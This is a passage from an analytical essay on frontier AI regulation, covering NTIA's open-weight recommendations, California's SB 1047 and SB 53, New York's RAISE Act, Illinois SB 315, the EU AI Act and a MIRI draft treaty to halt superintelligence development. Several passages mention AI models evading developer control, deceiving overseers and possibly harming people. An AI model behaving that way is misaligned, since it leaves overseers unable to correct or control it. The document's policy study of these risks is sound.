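| First | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
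| Second | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 3.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Tenth | 5.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

If the regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.5, all ten will pass, and attacks will succeed more than twice as often as before. A limit of 1.0 on the total increase would stop the fourth release, but its publisher could fairly complain that its model adds no more than each of the first three did. If the first three came from abroad, stopping the fourth would also leave their combined increase of 0.9 in place. A regulator needs the increase since the last release to judge what refusing one model would achieve, and the total to judge whether its policy as a whole allows too much.

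### The American decision to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the department, received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, recommended that the government monitor these models rather than restrict them. The agency found too little evidence either to conclude that restrictions were justified or to rule them out in the future.

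NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and compared future open models with closed ones, with other technologies and with the open models already released. The last comparison can allow small increases in risk from successive releases to add up to a large one. NTIA recognized at least part of this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

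It gave several reasons against restricting weights at that point. Restrictions would make advanced models less transparent and slow research, including on safety. They might drive investment and skilled people abroad, and they would not stop other countries from publishing models. Some commenters also argued that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as free speech. A ban would have prevented the government from gathering much of the evidence it needed to decide whether a ban was necessary.

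A ban could also miss models that people were already using to cause harm. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, but people used far smaller ones to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. Size was becoming a poor guide to ability, too. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat the 70-billion version of Llama 2 on several tests.

NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because the government would then struggle to understand the risks or prepare for them. It recommended audits and disclosure, which would be compulsory if appropriate. It also recommended research and tests of the leading closed models, because their abilities usually appear in open models months or years later. For each risk, the government would choose indicators, set thresholds and decide in advance which measures to consider if a model crossed them.

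The report gave an illustrative example of such triggers for weapons. Its two indicators are how much education a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. If a trigger were met, the government could consider restricting certain classes of models (both open weights and access to closed models), restricting the materials, or tightening control over fine-tuning services for closed models.

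| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
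| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

These triggers depend on what a person can do with a model's help, not on how much the latest release added. A series of small improvements would therefore eventually set them off, which avoids the problem with the moving baseline. The government could often control the materials instead, which would work against someone who already had the weights. Measuring the indicators would be the hard part, because testers would have to judge whether a hobbyist could make a weapon, and they couldn't let one try.

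The plan also depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between when an ability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. Suppose the runway is 12 months, and the government needs 4 months to test the closed model and then 14 to write a rule. The rule would arrive six months too late to keep the ability out of open models. NTIA wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

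## 2024–early 2026: from a vetoed safety bill to disclosure laws

In August 2024, a month after NTIA advised the federal government to monitor open models, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered the largest models, open or closed. The bill, introduced in February by state senator Scott Wiener, would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over the next two years, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that kept many of the bill's duties to publish and report, but not its ban on dangerous releases.

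### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Because both conditions had to hold, falling prices would have changed which models it covered. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. At half that price, a developer would have had to use more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to come under the bill. From 2027, a state agency could have reset the computing threshold every year, but only inflation adjustments or a new law could have changed the $100 million threshold.

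Before training a model, a developer had to have protection against its theft and misuse, a way to shut it down promptly, and a written safety plan. The plan had to describe the tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the plan but could black out trade secrets and anything whose release would threaten public safety.

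Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". This meant one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it
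- other harm of comparable gravity

If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to use.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere, which is a form of the marginal-risk test. Other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a developer could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. The baseline therefore would not have risen with each new large model.

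From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement for the attorney general. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including any theft or escape of weights that raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that rented out big computing clusters would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. This rule applied to clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

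The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a $1 billion training run, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The fines applied only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise the main remedy was a court order. Courts could also award damages, and could disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to escape liability. That would have removed one way of becoming judgment-proof, but it wouldn't have helped if the whole group of companies couldn't pay.

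### Fine-tuned copies and open weights

The early version of the bill worried publishers of open weights for good reason. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous ability nor came close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for later modifications, which is difficult when strangers will have the weights. A duty to shut a model down is even harder to meet once its weights are public.

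Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued against the bill in Fortune that August. She said that programmers would hesitate to build on open models that might later have to be deleted, and that the original developers would have to answer for misuse they couldn't predict.

The final text dealt with the shutdown problem by limiting the duty to training and to copies the developer controlled. It required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. The open-source community got one of nine seats on the board that would approve changes to the computing thresholds. Anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning a covered model became the developer of a new one, with their own duties. The bill sorted altered copies roughly as follows:

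| What somebody did to a covered model | Who had to guard against critical harm |
| --- | --- |
| Copied it unchanged, or combined it with other software | Original developer |
| Removed safeguards without fine-tuning | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it for more than $10 million, with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Original developer |
| Fine-tuned it for more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Whoever did the fine-tuning |
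| Fine-tuned it for less than $10 million | Unclear |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, but removing a model's refusals costs almost nothing. The original developer would probably still have been responsible, because other clauses required it to consider in its tests how people might modify the model after training.

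The amendments removed a duty that open developers could not have met, but the remaining standard was still difficult because an open model would have had to meet it without most of its safeguards. The bill might therefore still have effectively banned open weights above some level of ability.

I don't think that alone was a reason to reject it.

If a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning would turn a model into a competent guide to making a biological weapon, there seems to be little reason to let its publisher release it. The stronger objection to the bill was that the meaning of "unreasonable" was unclear. The bill would have required courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and most of those companies kept their weights closed.

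### The arguments over the veto

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments the big companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Many of those companies opposed it anyway. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. CBS News also reported fierce opposition from startups and several Democratic members of Congress. A company could consistently promise to test its models and oppose a law that required it, because it could reinterpret the voluntary White House commitments of 2023 whenever they became inconvenient.

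Opponents said the bill could hinder innovation and drive AI companies out of California (The Japan Times, 2024). Wiener replied that leaving wouldn't exempt them, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state.

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected instead to regulating models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected leaving the matter to the federal government.

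He had a point about size. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. They think legislators added that threshold to reassure startups, and that a regulator could have updated a definition much faster than the legislature could amend a law.

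Still, the danger from small models is a reason to cover more of them, not to exempt the largest. Regulating a model by where it is used makes sense if it screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but not if it could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger is the same in a hospital as in a homework app.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite Newsom's objection to regulating by size, but dropped the cost condition. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,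 or more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control.

The framework must cover how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from models used only internally. With each new model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

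SB 53 has no special exemption for open weights, but it requires much less of their publishers than SB 1047 would have. It doesn't require them to have a shutdown switch or to prevent harm from copies that other people have altered. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations of their own.

The reporting rules are weaker than they sound. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft until somebody is hurt. Under SB 1047, the theft could have been reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

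It is also unclear whether the law would have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was injured, and deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute each of these conditions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The bill originally had a $100 million cost threshold, like SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She thought it imposed broad duties without being specific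 enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban on deployment and brought the act into line with California's law.

The narrowed RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This power matters more than the shorter deadline because the office can respond to new developments without waiting for the legislature.

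Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack formal audit experience.

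| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
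| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines are small for companies of this size. Even a company just big enough to count as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine for a violation. SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

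### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, goes further than the American state laws. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

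Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models that were trained with less computation but have similar capabilities. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

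A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. Winter and Bullock point out that it calls for much more detail than the state laws do, and that some of that detail goes to the European AI Office without becoming public.

Open models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open and the weights are public, the developer doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses, but must still have the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, so a licence like Llama 2's would not qualify. The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk, so the most capable open models have the same duties as closed ones.

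Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates models, not companies, and often leaves it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. SB 1047's ratio was almost the same, at 30%.

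In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that means up to $300 million, a hundred times the highest fine in New York or Illinois. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The package did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

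### Attempts to override the states

American companies would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. State laws on frontier safety are fairly uniform so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in California, New York and Illinois, and Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in the first two states to need only modest changes for most of the Illinois law. The complaint about differing state laws is stronger for the many other state laws on AI.

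In 2025 some members of Congress tried to preempt state AI laws, that is, to override them with federal law. A budget bill that June included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Its sponsors later shortened the moratorium to five years, exempted some general laws and applied it only to states that accepted certain federal money for broadband. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

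President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. But a president can't repeal a state law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon after it was issued. Illinois also passed SB 315 despite the order.

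Winter and Bullock accept that the federal government should eventually take over regulating frontier models, but they object to displacing state laws before there is anything to replace them. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad moratorium would be hard to reverse and federal rules might not follow for years. They also argue that the United States has never overridden state regulation of a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it federally.

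The state laws offer a more modest solution. California can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, and New York has a similar provision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the federal alternative to include outside audits. A company could then report to one authority, and the states would give up their rules only if federal ones replaced them.

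### Whether to begin with disclosure

*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock, is the fullest defence of starting with disclosure. They argue that nobody knows what the most powerful future systems will be able to do, and that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. A detailed rule written now may therefore miss the real danger and then be hard to repeal. Their example is a 1992 law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But they think governments should start at once on hiring experts, setting up secure testing and learning to handle sensitive information, and spend almost without limit, because this work takes years.

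Reporting requirements place a lighter burden on companies. Winter and Bullock write that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Winter and Bullock distinguish publishing information from reporting it to the government. Publication lets academics and campaigners look for problems, while confidential reports can include details that would help a competitor or attacker if published. They think states are poorly equipped to handle such reports and would leave most of them to the federal government. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, because SB 53 adds protection only for employees whose job involves dealing with safety risks.

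One objection is that none of these measures prevents the release of a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock themselves give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They think a company could probably have released such a model to the public without warning and without breaking any law. SB 53 would have required a covered developer to publish its risk assessment, but only by the day of release.

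SB 53 makes a company follow its own safety framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Even so, in February 2026 Johnston's group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance", according to Nolan (2026), and the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. Disclosure let outsiders compare a company's conduct with a published promise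 that had become legally binding, but the episode doesn't show that anyone will be penalized for breaking one.

There is little other evidence on compliance. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will be anonymous and won't include incidents that companies failed to report. A low number of incidents could mean that the models are safe, that the definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies are withholding reports.

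Illinois's audits will only partly help with the last of these. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check both whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. The Illinois law mainly covers the first, so a company that follows a weak plan perfectly could get an excellent report.

Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium on state laws partly because Congress legislates so slowly. That slowness also makes it risky to wait for disclosure to reveal a danger before granting the power to block a model. Their essay suggests getting around this with rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, much like NTIA's triggers for open models. A legislature could decide in advance that a regulator may stop a model's release if tests show it gives novices substantial help with biological weapons.

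Winter and Bullock are wary of giving governments broad emergency powers, and cite the Department of War's attempt to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. A narrow power that could be used only under published conditions would be harder to abuse than a general one, but none of the three states included such a power in its law. Anthropic had supported all three laws, but by June 2026 its CEO, Amodei, was calling for binding tests.

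## 2025–2026: proposals for an international halt

As American states settled for disclosure laws, campaigners who feared extinction asked for more than they had in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had demanded a worldwide halt in TIME, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. They repeat Yudkowsky's warning that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental work, would kill everybody if built with methods like today's. Training can make a model behave well, but nobody can choose its goals directly or read them from its weights. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

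### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should not be lifted before scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it.

More than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The institute released a poll with the statement. Its main results, as quoted in a comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), were that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5% supported fast,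 unregulated development. The poll shows support for a condition on superhuman AI, but it is much less clear from the answers how people would feel if the next ordinary model were never released.

One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The new statement would prohibit only a kind of AI that did not yet exist, for as long as necessary. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also makes it harder to enforce, because nobody can tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent. A regulator would have to set the limit somewhere below superintelligence, and the signatories did not say where. A low limit would halt frontier training, while a high one would change little for companies.

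Requiring scientific consensus before lifting the ban raises a similar problem. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of completely losing control of AI at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who expect a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Scientists this far apart may not agree for a long time, and a determined minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

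### A draft treaty

A few weeks after the statement, researchers at MIRI wrote out what such a prohibition might require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would run the system day to day. The draft limits training as follows:

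| Computation | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an older model | Banned |

The proposal would halt all frontier training, although its purpose is to prevent superintelligence. Its limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold in California's disclosure law, and DeepSeek had already used three times the proposed limit to train V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. The technical body could allow exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests, and people could keep using existing models.

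To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into registered buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could retain ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

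New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered building.

They would then have to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity consumption, or rerun a declared job to see whether the result matches. They could also link the chips with slow cables. Training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips answer questions. The two are becoming harder to tell apart, because reinforcement learning, a form of training, uses much of its computation to generate answers. If inspectors could not tell what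 a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it only once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough.

They argue that a halt can be justified without the book's near-certainty of doom, because many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10% and no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. Charles Jones's figures make the case for a very long halt less clear. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population. Over 20 years that adds up to 10%, which equals the expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction. A 20-year halt would then have to remove the whole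 risk just to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Someone who counts future generations would still favour the halt, as would someone who expects little medical progress from AI. A halt of a few years is much easier to defend on these numbers.

### Models that anyone can already download

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them had public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these, so their draft limits only further training and does not recall open-weight models.

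The limit of 10²³ operations is meant to prevent large improvements. It would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards, which takes a few dozen examples. The treaty would therefore leave the danger of misuse roughly unchanged from the day it took effect. That danger was tolerable with the models of 2025, but it grows with every stronger open model released before a treaty. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, limits on training are no longer enough and governments have to control its use as well. It is hard to see how governments could do that for a model stored on thousands of private disks.

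### Whether inspectors could find hidden training

A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so the chips the draft leaves unregistered are of little use for cheating. A larger secret cluster would be more useful. The table applies the draft's assumptions about speed and price to larger clusters and lists the results alongside what Scher and colleagues say about finding them.

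| H100s | Cost of the chips | How easy to find | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | $0.5 million | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | $3 million | Probably difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

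Any government, and many companies, could afford 1,000 chips and break the limit in under two weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing. But with the algorithms of 2025, this would produce a model weaker than DeepSeek's V3, which anyone can download. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would either take years or require a cluster that intelligence services could probably find. So the system seems able to catch the violations that matter most, as long as dangerous models need that much computation. However, the detection figures are the researchers' own estimates, and nobody has tested them against a country trying to hide.

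The draft has other ways to catch cheats. It offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter a great deal, since people working on a secret superintelligence might be frightened of it. It also allows inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country.

A serious flaw in these inspections is that the United States and China could each veto one on its own territory, because the executive council has to approve every inspection by consensus and at first they are its only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely on their own spies as well, and a refused inspection would itself be a warning. Even so, copying the convention's voting rule would be an obvious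 improvement.

### Cheaper algorithms and the ban on research

Better algorithms would weaken the ceiling even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. To stay as effective, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three, so governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers.

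This is why the draft also bans research on more efficient training for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosis or robotics, could continue.

Suppose progress in algorithms continues at a share p of its normal rate. The computation needed for a given ability then falls by a factor of 3^p each year. A legal run of 10²⁴ operations will match a run of 10²⁶ with the starting algorithms after

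log 100 / (p × log 3) ≈ 4.2/p years

Without a research ban (p = 1), that takes about four years. It takes eight years if the ban stops half of all progress, and about 17 if it stops three-quarters. To make a halt last more than 20 years with a fixed ceiling, the ban would have to stop roughly four-fifths of all progress. The technical body could also keep lowering the ceiling, but it would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Sudden discoveries are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved as much computation as almost two ordinary years of progress.

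A ban on publishing and funding such research would probably slow it a lot, because most scientists want legal jobs and an audience for their work. The leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, by the draft's estimate, and perhaps only hundreds of them are essential. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. A handful of people trying to develop an entirely different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

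The ban would also face legal trouble in the United States. The closest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech.

Keeping track of researchers works only while people do most of the research. Scher and colleagues concede that if AI systems could do much of it, inspectors would have to examine how people use existing models, which is more invasive and may be impossible. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously good enough to do that much research. That assumption has quickly become dated. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

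### Force against countries outside the treaty

Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making machines to countries that stayed out. If one of those countries started work towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft authorises any member to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not annex territory or change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

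That promise binds only those who sign. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on self-defence under the United Nations Charter, which recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and many governments reject striking before a threat is imminent. The draft's precedents include the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents show that powerful states sometimes attack weaker ones over a dangerous technology, but no state has attacked a major nuclear power for that reason.

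Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI chips. The draft acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If the United States or China left, there would be no safe way to make it give up its chips. The treaty could last between those two countries only as long as each believed that breaking it would endanger itself.

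Nora Belrose feared in 2023 that an authority able to enforce a pause could become tyrannical. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is a fair point against anyone who expects companies to succeed in controlling superintelligence, but it is weaker within Scher and colleagues' own argument, because they think companies will probably fail.

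### Whether China would comply

The most common objection to a halt is that China would not join, or would join and cheat. Scher and colleagues agree that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both agreed to halt but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country might overtake them after a couple of years.

They answer that a race to superintelligence has no winner. Whether a government would act on this depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose a government values winning the race at a tenth of what it would lose through extinction, and that its rival keeps the agreement. Cheating is then worthwhile only if 0.1 × (1 − r) is greater than r, where r is the chance that racing ends in extinction, which means r must be below about 9%. A government that puts the risk at 20% has good reason to comply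 as long as it can verify that the other side does too. One that puts it at 1% will want to cheat however many inspectors there are, because inspectors can only raise the chance of getting caught. The treaty therefore depends on what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe about the risk at least as much as on verification.

China's leaders have moved some way towards taking existential risk from AI seriously. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Qing added that in an intelligence explosion, models might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival, and that no single country can handle such risks. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie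 Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. In its AI safety framework, the Chinese government also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

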